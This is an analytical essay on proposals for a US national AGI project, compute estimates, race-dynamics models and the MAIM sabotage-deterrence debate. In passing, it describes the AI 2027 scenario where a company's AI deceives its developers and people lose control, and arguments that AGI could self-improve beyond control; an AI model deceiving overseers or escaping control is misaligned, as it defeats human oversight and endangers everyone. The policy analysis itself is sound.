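Some Americans have urged Washington to create a single national AGI project, although Beijing, as far as outsiders can tell, has not merged its own laboratories into one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. That November a congressional commission recommended a similar programme, but Congress has not created one.

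### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was plausible. The computing used to train leading models had grown about threefold a year, and better algorithms had added a similar gain. He expected four more years of this growth to bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, to GPT-4 in 2023. He predicted that companies would then put millions of copies of the AGI to work on AI research, and that superintelligence might follow within about a year.

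He also assumed that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. Aschenbrenner expects a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to give as great an advantage, because automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks that even nuclear weapons wouldn't protect the weaker side, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

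The Gulf War is weak evidence for that last claim. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a country that has them can retaliate even if only a few survive an attack. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave about six. The attacker would have to rely on weapons untested in war to find almost all the warheads at once. James Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI therefore seems more likely to be right, at least for the first years.

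Aschenbrenner believed China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing what it could not invent. He thought Chinese factories could already make good enough chips, and that the limit on the largest data centres would be electricity, which China adds much faster than the United States does. So far he has been only partly right. Chinese models have stayed within several months of American ones, but China has too few chips, despite having plenty of electricity.

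His last premise was that American companies' security was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal their algorithms, or the finished model itself. He estimated that the companies' better algorithms might soon be worth as much to them as a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger. He concluded that only a government could vet the staff, isolate the buildings and keep out a foreign intelligence service. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 Washington would run an AGI project through the leading companies, much as the Pentagon works with its contractors, and that the core researchers would move to a secure site.

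The premise about security is probably the best supported of the four, but it doesn't justify a state-led race. Washington could require companies to guard their models as closely as weapons makers guard their designs, without changing the pace of development. The case for speeding up depends on the claims that AGI would give a decisive advantage and that China is determined to get it.

### What the commission recommended, and on what evidence

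Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members, from both parties, approved the report.

The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating for AI equipment, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Such an arrangement is closer to the Apollo programme, which Kuiken also mentioned, than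 to the government-owned Manhattan Project.

The definition of AGI would cause trouble in any such contract. The commission wrote that AGI is "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but also that it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. A company could claim to have delivered AGI under the first description and still be years away from the second.

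The commission's evidence doesn't show that China was racing towards AGI. In the chapter on AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, that each country had some advantages in data, and that China was investing heavily in AI for economic growth and its armed forces. But the report, which is almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always as part of the commission's own recommendation. It also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the published report contains nothing to support that claim.

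American politicians have made this kind of mistake before. In the late 1950s they warned of a "missile gap" and expanded the US arsenal, although the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. But the commission received classified briefings, so it may have known more than it published. DeepSeek's R1, which appeared two months later, showed that China's AI ability was closer to America's than many Americans had assumed, but it did not show that China had a state AGI programme.

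The commission seems to have moved on from the proposal. Its top recommendation in November 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. An AGI project was not among the public priorities, although one recommendation on AI is classified.

### How large a training run could the government organise?

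In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4. They expected companies to carry out runs of a similar size around 2030, so the project would reach that scale about two years sooner. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

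Berg and Ho base their estimate on past spending. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year and Apollo 0.8%. The same shares of GDP today would be $122 billion and $244 billion. They assume three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with four-fifths of the money going to hardware and chip performance per dollar improving by 30% a year. All the chips then train one model for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, using 8-bit numbers, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers. This implies chips equal to 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure lies between the two results.

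They estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Washington could use its priority powers to direct that capacity to the project.

The power estimate is probably much too low. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would draw 34 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Better chips would roughly halve that. The rest of the gap between 34 gigawatts and the estimate seems to come from assuming that chips running at 40% of their top speed use only 40% of their full power. In practice, they use most of their full power even while waiting for data. Without that assumption, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity.

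The table compares the estimate with what companies had by 2026. The world's stock of chips follows from Epoch AI's estimate of Google's share.

| | Berg and Ho's national project | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $122–244 billion a year | $720–740 billion in 2026, by four companies and for all purposes |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 27 million | about 20 million in the whole world |
| Power at one site | 7.4 GW | about 1 GW |
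| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known runs of 2025) |

Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would total $732 billion, about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026 alone. Private investors have therefore supplied the money that a national project was supposed to provide. But the companies have not produced a training run close to the one Berg and Ho describe, because they divide their chips among many sites, use a large share of them to serve customers, and train many models rather than one giant one. Epoch AI counts xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

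Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that American data centres were reaching a gigawatt each. If a one-gigawatt site devoted its Nvidia Blackwell racks to one job for 100 days, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations, only 4% of Berg and Ho's figure.

Washington could still contribute by putting the country's AI computing under one organisation. Berg and Ho calculate that this would make the largest training run four to five times bigger and bring progress forward by about a year, even without new power plants. But the chips used for the run could not serve the customers whose payments help finance new chips. A giant run also needs months of smaller trial runs, which money cannot entirely replace. And if a war over Taiwan prompted the project, the war would also cut off the supply of chips.

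### Would fewer racers be safer?

A national project might still make AI safer by ending the competition among American companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, presents a simple mathematical model that helps test this idea.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

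The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 1, a team that drops all precautions can just make up for the largest possible difference in capability. If μ is larger, dropping precautions helps less.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

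Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all teams choose the same safety level, s. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. When it wins instead of a rival, its expected payoff rises from s(1 − e) to s, which is a gain of se. The expected benefit is therefore εse/μ.
- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins now carry an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

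No team wants to change its safety level when the benefit equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If μ is at least as large as ne, the teams choose complete safety (s = 1). Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

Five companies that are moderately hostile to one another (e = 0.4) run the same risk of disaster as two states that are as hostile as the model allows (e = 1). In both races ne = 2, so with μ = 1 the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The states' greater hostility cancels the benefit of having three fewer racers. The race between the states would be safer than the race among the companies only if the companies' enmity were above 0.4.

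The paper also gives formulas for teams that know more about capabilities. They produce these chances of disaster for the same two races:

| What teams know | Five companies, e = 0.4 | Two states, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only their own | 68% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 60% | 67% |

Both races become more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because weak teams learn that they must take risks to win, and a leader with a close rival learns that it can't take precautions without risking its lead. This is consistent with Sarah Kreps's case for a more open race, which concerns the risk of war. Openness may make war less likely and still encourage teams to neglect safety.

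The percentages only illustrate the reasoning, since nobody can measure e or μ. The model also leaves out much of what matters in the debate over a national project. All teams draw their capability from the same range, so the model can't represent a country that starts with a large lead. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, although American companies probably fear China more than one another. It also doesn't allow anyone to steal an AI system, attack a data centre, regulate a company or improve the methods for controlling AI. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications and suggest versions with different levels of enmity or a race that unfolds over time.

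Even so, the model is a useful warning about a common argument for nationalisation. Merging five companies reduces the number of racers, but the benefit can disappear if the merger also convinces Beijing that it faces a hostile state project.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing are also the reasons not to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about survival. They conclude from these assumptions that racing is dangerous at three stages.

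War could come before the project is finished. If China believed that an American project would destroy its nuclear deterrent, it would have good reason to sabotage the project or even launch a limited attack on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger, and think none of them helps. If China did not understand what was at stake, the United States would have no race to win. If Washington tried to hide the project, the huge building sites and power use would reveal it. And if China held back because it expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Chinese spying wouldn't remove the danger either, since China could keep up if its spies succeeded and would have more reason to attack if they failed.

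The next danger is losing control of the finished system. An AI can give one country a decisive advantage only if it improves very quickly, because otherwise rivals would notice and keep pace or interfere. But the faster it improves, the less time researchers have to check that their methods of control still work, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army.

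If the project avoided both dangers, a few people in one company or agency would control a system stronger than any army. They would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and American voters as over China. A race would make this outcome more likely, because the project would have to work quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with the made-up payoffs in the table, where each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

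| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back with probability p, the United States has an expected payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so on these numbers even weak checks on China's behaviour would be enough to justify it.

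The result depends heavily on how much a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, Washington would need to be more than 50% confident that China was holding back before holding back itself. If it were above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, and the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's picture of lasting American dominance implies a very high payoff, while Katzke and Futerman's three dangers imply a low one, so they disagree mostly about what happens to a country that wins.

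Distrust can lead to a race even between governments that accept the dangers. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, Washington thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when and why self-interest could instead drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

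Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying compliance with an agreement, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, when several companies run enormous data centres for paying customers. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed less computing power.

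They are more persuasive about war, but the danger doesn't require China to believe in superintelligence as firmly as Aschenbrenner does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Such a war would also stop much of the race by cutting off the supply of most advanced AI chips.

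The trap argument is strongest against people who share all of Aschenbrenner's beliefs. Someone who expects AGI to bring a large but not decisive advantage can reject part of the argument, since China would then have less reason to risk a war. But that person also has less reason to want a Manhattan Project, because the US could survive coming second.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the commission's proposal soon after it appeared. He argued that an AGI would be better than people at AI research and could therefore improve and copy itself very quickly, while nobody has a reliable way to control such a system. He calls the AGI race a suicide race because the country that built AGI first would endanger itself rather than gain a weapon. He wants both countries to develop specialised AI tools, which people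 can control, under safety standards that each government sets at home in its own interest.

Aschenbrenner replies that control is unsolved but solvable, and that a country needs time to solve it. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months at the most dangerous moment, or move much of its computing from improving AI to making it safe, but a two-month lead would allow neither. He dismisses a treaty as fanciful, at least until superintelligence exists, because each side would fear that the other could abandon it and win within months.

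"AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, describes how a government might use a lead. It has two endings. In one, the leading American company finds signs that its AI is deceiving it but continues at full speed, and people eventually lose control. In the other, a committee of company leaders and officials decides to slow down. The company shuts off the suspect AI, returns to an older model, and brings in outside researchers. It then trains new models that must reason in plain English, so that people can read their plans.

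To keep the lead while this happens, the president in the scenario forces other American companies to sell most of their computing power to the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The company eventually builds a superintelligence it can control, and the United States makes a deal with China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't endorse all these choices, and they consider the technical part optimistic. The committee also ends up with enormous power, which is the last of Katzke and Futerman's dangers.

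The best argument for a national project is that a government in control of all the competing companies could make every one of them pause, which the companies cannot do on their own. The US could then use its full lead over China for safety.

But a six-month pause would use up almost all of the current American lead of about seven months. Theft could shorten the lead further, and so could an openly hostile American project, which would give Beijing a strong reason to start its own. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a lead of only four years, because spies passed its designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

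A project would also need a rule on when to stop. The commission asked for contracts and priority supplies to win the race, but attached no safety conditions to either. An agency with that mission and budget would struggle to justify a pause to Congress while China was still working. Unless its founders set a stopping rule in advance, a national project would probably use most of its lead to go faster rather than to pause.

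### The Genesis Mission

The federal programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which is for AI in science rather than AGI. President Trump made the comparison in the executive order that launched it in November 2025. Berg and Ho noted in July 2025 that the Department of Energy had already made the comparison repeatedly for AI in general.

The order tells the Department of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models for particular fields, AI agents that can test hypotheses, and robotic laboratories that can carry out experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, materials and chips. It had 270 days, until late August 2026, to demonstrate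 a first version of the platform on at least one of these challenges. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for early work. In July 2026 the White House counted $5 billion across all agencies, which is about 2% of what Berg and Ho's project would spend in one year at the Apollo rate.

By mid-2026, the mission's publicly announced work was mostly preparation. The department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, and published 26 challenges. It had also ordered new computers. The largest, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, with about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s. Berg and Ho's project would have over a hundred times Solstice's computing power.

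Genesis is still not an AGI project. The order calls for models that are tools for particular sciences, not a general system that matches people. The companies keep their own chips, researchers and commercial models, and can still compete with one another. Genesis may speed up AGI slightly by giving them scientific data and users with high demands, but the government gains no control over when they train a new model or how they use it.

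Genesis could still make a later AGI project easier to start. The Energy Department is gaining experience running AI on secure machines, and its agreements give it regular contact with the leading AI companies. But a president who wanted to go further would have to get computing power and staff from those companies, by paying for them or by force of law.

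## The proposal to deter AGI projects by threat of sabotage

If Washington started a Manhattan Project for AGI, Beijing might try to sabotage it. Katzke and Futerman treat that danger as a reason not to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes that governments use the threat of sabotage to restrain each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

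The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, which should deter it from trying.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, separates the idea into a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China will threaten or carry out sabotage. The recommendation is that people should try to bring about a world where both countries advance slowly and safely under that threat. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the result would be terrible.

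### From fear to restraint

Suppose an American project is close to building superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, China is in danger along with everyone else, and if they keep control, they may be able to overpower China. The argument is that the Chinese government therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it trusts American engineers to keep control, and that the US government would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

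Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the decisive stage to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous lead in ability, so rivals might think even a short lead worth a war.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rivals also have the means to act. Frontier training depends on billions of dollars of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories guard their secrets poorly. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

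A state could respond in escalating steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, moving on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down and shows it that worse may follow. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not call for these attacks and treats physical force as a last resort.

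A government that expects a rival to sabotage its AGI project has little reason to spend a fortune on it, and would do better to accept slower development that the rival can tolerate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this standoff will arise on its own but need maintaining. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would consider a threat, prepare limited forms of sabotage, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help each side tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want neither side to shield its AI projects so heavily that the other suspects it of preparing a bid for dominance.

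States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that governments will take risks to keep a weapon from an enemy, though the attacks did not stop North Korea from getting a bomb. They are weaker evidence that the United States and China would sabotage each other, since none of the targets could hit American cities with nuclear weapons at the time.

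### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The table compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. It draws mainly on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, which lists the conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable and finds that MAIM meets few of them.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Loss of an AI project, with wider attacks as a last resort |
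| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Trigger | Missile launches, which satellites and radar detect within minutes | Progress inside a laboratory, which may look like ordinary work |
| Reliability | Very high, because enough weapons survive a first strike | Unknown, because no state has tried to stop a large AI programme this way |
| Identifying the attacker | Usually easy | Easy after a missile strike, often hard after a cyberattack |

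Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that it does not depend on retaliation, because a state would disable a threatening project without waiting for an attack. It also matters little who carries out the sabotage, since a developer who expects to lose the project has a reason to hold back regardless. And MAIM needs to work for less time than nuclear deterrence. It has to prevent a dangerous race only for some years, until the two countries can check each other's conduct more reliably.

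This answers the objection about attribution, but the difference in timing is a serious problem. A nuclear power can safely wait because it can still retaliate after being hit, whereas a state that waits too long under MAIM may lose the ability to retaliate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this contrast in a formula. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, which would bring it a gain V. If it fails, it suffers the damage of nuclear war, D. It pays an initial cost, I, either way. It is indifferent between striking and waiting when

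πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Suppose π is 0.9 and I is 10. The state will then strike only for a gain above 122 if D is 1,000, or above 1,122 if D is 10,000. The standoff is therefore safer when a nuclear war would be more destructive.

In the paper's model of an AGI race, D drops out of the formula. The winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot strike back, and a country that holds back gets no protection from a disaster its rival may cause. So neither side waits, even if it greatly fears a disaster. MAIM would restore a penalty for racing, but a much smaller one than nuclear retaliation.

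Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that this penalty is large enough. A state that gives up its project to comply with the threat is no better off than if it had lost the project to sabotage, so it might as well try. Handrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real, but slowing a race and learning more about it falls short of deterring it.

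### A worked illustration

A simple rule shows how much depends on what a government knows. Sabotage pays if

p × q × L > C

where p is the government's confidence that the rival's project is near success, q is the chance that sabotage works, L is the loss if the rival wins and C is the cost of retaliation. All the numbers here are invented. If L is 100, q is 50% and C is 20, sabotage pays once p exceeds 40%.

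| Situation | p | q | p × q × L | C | Does the government attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is close, and it shows | 80% | 50% | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| The rival is close but hides it | 20% | 50% | 10 | 20 | No |
| The rival is not close but is stockpiling chips | 60% | 50% | 30 | 20 | Yes, by mistake |
| The rival is close and well protected | 80% | 20% | 16 | 20 | No |
| The rival is close and promises massive retaliation | 80% | 50% | 40 | 50 | No |
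| The rival may be close, and covert sabotage is cheap | 30% | 10% | 3 | 2 | Yes, covertly |

The threat of sabotage doesn't deter a rival that can hide its progress. A government could also misread what it sees and attack by mistake. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud service.

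Better spying helps less than one might expect, because real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose that a rival is near success in 100 of 1,000 situations. An intelligence service raises the alarm in 80% of those cases, but also in 20% of the other 900. That makes 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so an alarm is right only 31% of the time. The government waits, because this is below the 40% at which it would attack. If two independent and equally accurate sources both raise the alarm, the probability that the rival is near success rises to 64% and the government attacks, but 36% of such attacks would hit a rival that was not near success.

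If the government feared superintelligence twice as much, L would be 200 and sabotage would be worthwhile above a confidence of 20%. One alarm would then be enough to trigger an attack, and about 69% of its attacks would be mistakes. MAIM depends on governments believing that superintelligence would be decisive, since otherwise they would not risk a war over it, but the same belief makes them attack on weaker evidence.

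The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter the developer. If the rival's spies notice a real breakthrough 80% of the time and sabotage works half the time, 60% of attempts to build superintelligence still succeed. A government that expects success to bring world dominance would probably accept those odds.

### Can a rival see the danger in time?

The fullest critique on this point, by Jason Ross Arnold, appeared in AI Frontiers, even though Hendrycks edits the magazine. Arnold argues that states would watch chips, computing power and data centres, while a breakthrough might come from a better algorithm, a new model design or more efficient use of data. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 surprised them, and a secret model would be harder to notice than R1, which the company released openly. A government could also spread false information to make its programme look weaker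 than it is.

The two countries cannot monitor each other's AI projects equally well. China's laboratories publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but Arnold thinks Chinese spies can enter American companies more easily than American spies can enter Chinese ones. Spying could also cause conflict. An agent who can find out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can often steal its methods too, and the target cannot tell which the agent came to do.

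Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They want inspections and other forms of verification to replace guesswork over time, and they expect governments to adopt these only under the pressure of deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular. A state is supposed to demand inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections it cannot tell which projects are dangerous.

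MIRI's criticism seems right for the early years, when MAIM would depend on spying alone. Beijing and Washington could avoid the circularity by agreeing on inspections for other reasons, but then the agreement would provide much of the restraint that is supposed to come from the threat of sabotage.

A state that threatens sabotage also has to be able to tell when a rival has crossed a line it has set. Hendrycks's example of such a line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that laboratories will approach this point gradually, as AI takes over one research task after another, so the state may never find a moment that justifies an attack. Even developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training by giving it better tools.

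Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested how devastating it would have to be. Governments could start with ambiguous warnings and make them more precise through regular talks. But everyone would immediately notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory could go from automating 70% of its research one month to 75% the next without any obvious sign. The comparison would hold only if talks produced a measurable limit.

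The last stage may also go too fast for a rival to respond. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, thinks a recursion could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. Even months might not be enough for a government to notice the change, believe it and agree on what to do. The US Commerce Department reportedly held up action against suspected chip smugglers for half a year after the president had first approved it. Armed forces can act much faster, but only once political leaders have decided what to do.

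MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can see a chip factory or a data centre more easily than an algorithm. But this would forbid much of what American and Chinese companies already do for paying customers.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

Even a successful attack may only delay a project. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an earlier copy if someone damages the current one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A large AI project's operators could also notice an attack and switch off machines before it spread.

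MIRI reports that in war games where players act for the United States and China, both sides often covertly sabotage each other's AI projects. In the games it describes, the sabotage slows every project but stops none. This fits the last row of the table above, where covert sabotage is worthwhile even if it rarely works, because it costs little. Such games are weak evidence about real attacks, since they depend on what the players and organisers believe, but they do show that mutual sabotage need not lead to restraint.

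Computing power is also spread over many places. A one-gigawatt site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would hold the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, roughly 6% of the world's AI computing power. Losing it would be a disaster for one company but would leave the United States with most of its capacity. If the long-distance training Liu Yunjie has tested also works for the largest models, moving a training run to another site will become easier.

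Hendrycks and Khoja counter that protecting AI development from every kind of attack would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind. An unsigned reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that states could threaten to attack any attempt to build a large underground data centre. The reply concedes that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but argues that these problems matter less while security is terrible and there are few frontier data centres.

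A delay could still be useful. Sabotage that delays a leader by six months would almost cancel the average American lead of seven months. The weaker country might then catch up, or both might use the time to negotiate. But in the rule above, the attacker avoids the whole loss L only if sabotage stops the rival for good. If it only postpones the rival's victory, the benefit is smaller and the risk of war is the same.

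### How an attack could lead to war

The target of an attack may have its own deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. A Chinese leader would have to weigh an uncertain danger from superintelligence against an immediate danger of nuclear war. Many leaders would choose to wait, and an American government that expected this could ignore the threat of sabotage.

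People today also see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and they describe a bid for dominance through superintelligence as the real aggression. That argument may persuade a government that already feels threatened, but it will not stop the attacked country from retaliating, because that country will probably describe its project as defensive.

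Better cyber defences could make a crisis more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI companies learn to stop covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks will remain, and a crisis would then jump to its most dangerous stage. But laboratories that are easy to sabotage are also easy for criminals, terrorists and states to steal from. *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so it needs companies to be secure against thieves but not against foreign armed forces. In practice, it is hard to provide the first kind of security without much of the second.

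Another danger is that each side may expect the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack before it does. Arnold thinks this could turn MAIM into a race to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would push rational states towards early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that a known scale of responses gives leaders options short of war. They are right that the danger comes from poor information, but a scale of responses calms a crisis only if both sides interpret each step in the same way, and the victim of a covert attack may not see it as a warning.

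The attacker might also be the country that is ahead. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) argues that a war over AGI is unlikely, but that a country would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. A related RAND study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds the risk highest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. If the United States keeps its lead, it is therefore at least as likely as China to strike first, contrary to what most discussions of MAIM assume.

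### Other ways to avert an attack

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into protection, retaliation and reassurance. The United States could make its AI projects hard to damage, threaten to punish an attacker, or persuade China that it doesn't need to attack.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour protecting American AI development so that it could survive an attack and carry on. China would then gain little by attacking. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which keeps the peace by leaving both countries' projects vulnerable. Protection suits a country that wants to continue its AI development, but it does nothing to calm a rival that fears the result. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version, in which Washington also hides its progress and threatens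 massive retaliation. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

Reassurance has received less attention. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They admit that such promises are hard to believe, because the gain from breaking one could far outweigh any damage to America's reputation, and a later president may have different goals. They suggest combining diplomacy with measures that are harder to reverse, such as new limits on who can order the use of powerful AI in war, or rules built into AI models about respecting other countries' sovereignty.

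China's doubts make the task easier. Beijing cannot be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Suppose it gives the first an 80% chance, and each of the others an 80% chance if those before it hold. The chance that all three are true is then 51%, above the 40% at which sabotage became worthwhile in the illustration. If reassurance lowers only the last figure, to 50%, the combined chance falls to 32% and sabotage is no longer worthwhile, even though Beijing still does not fully trust Washington.

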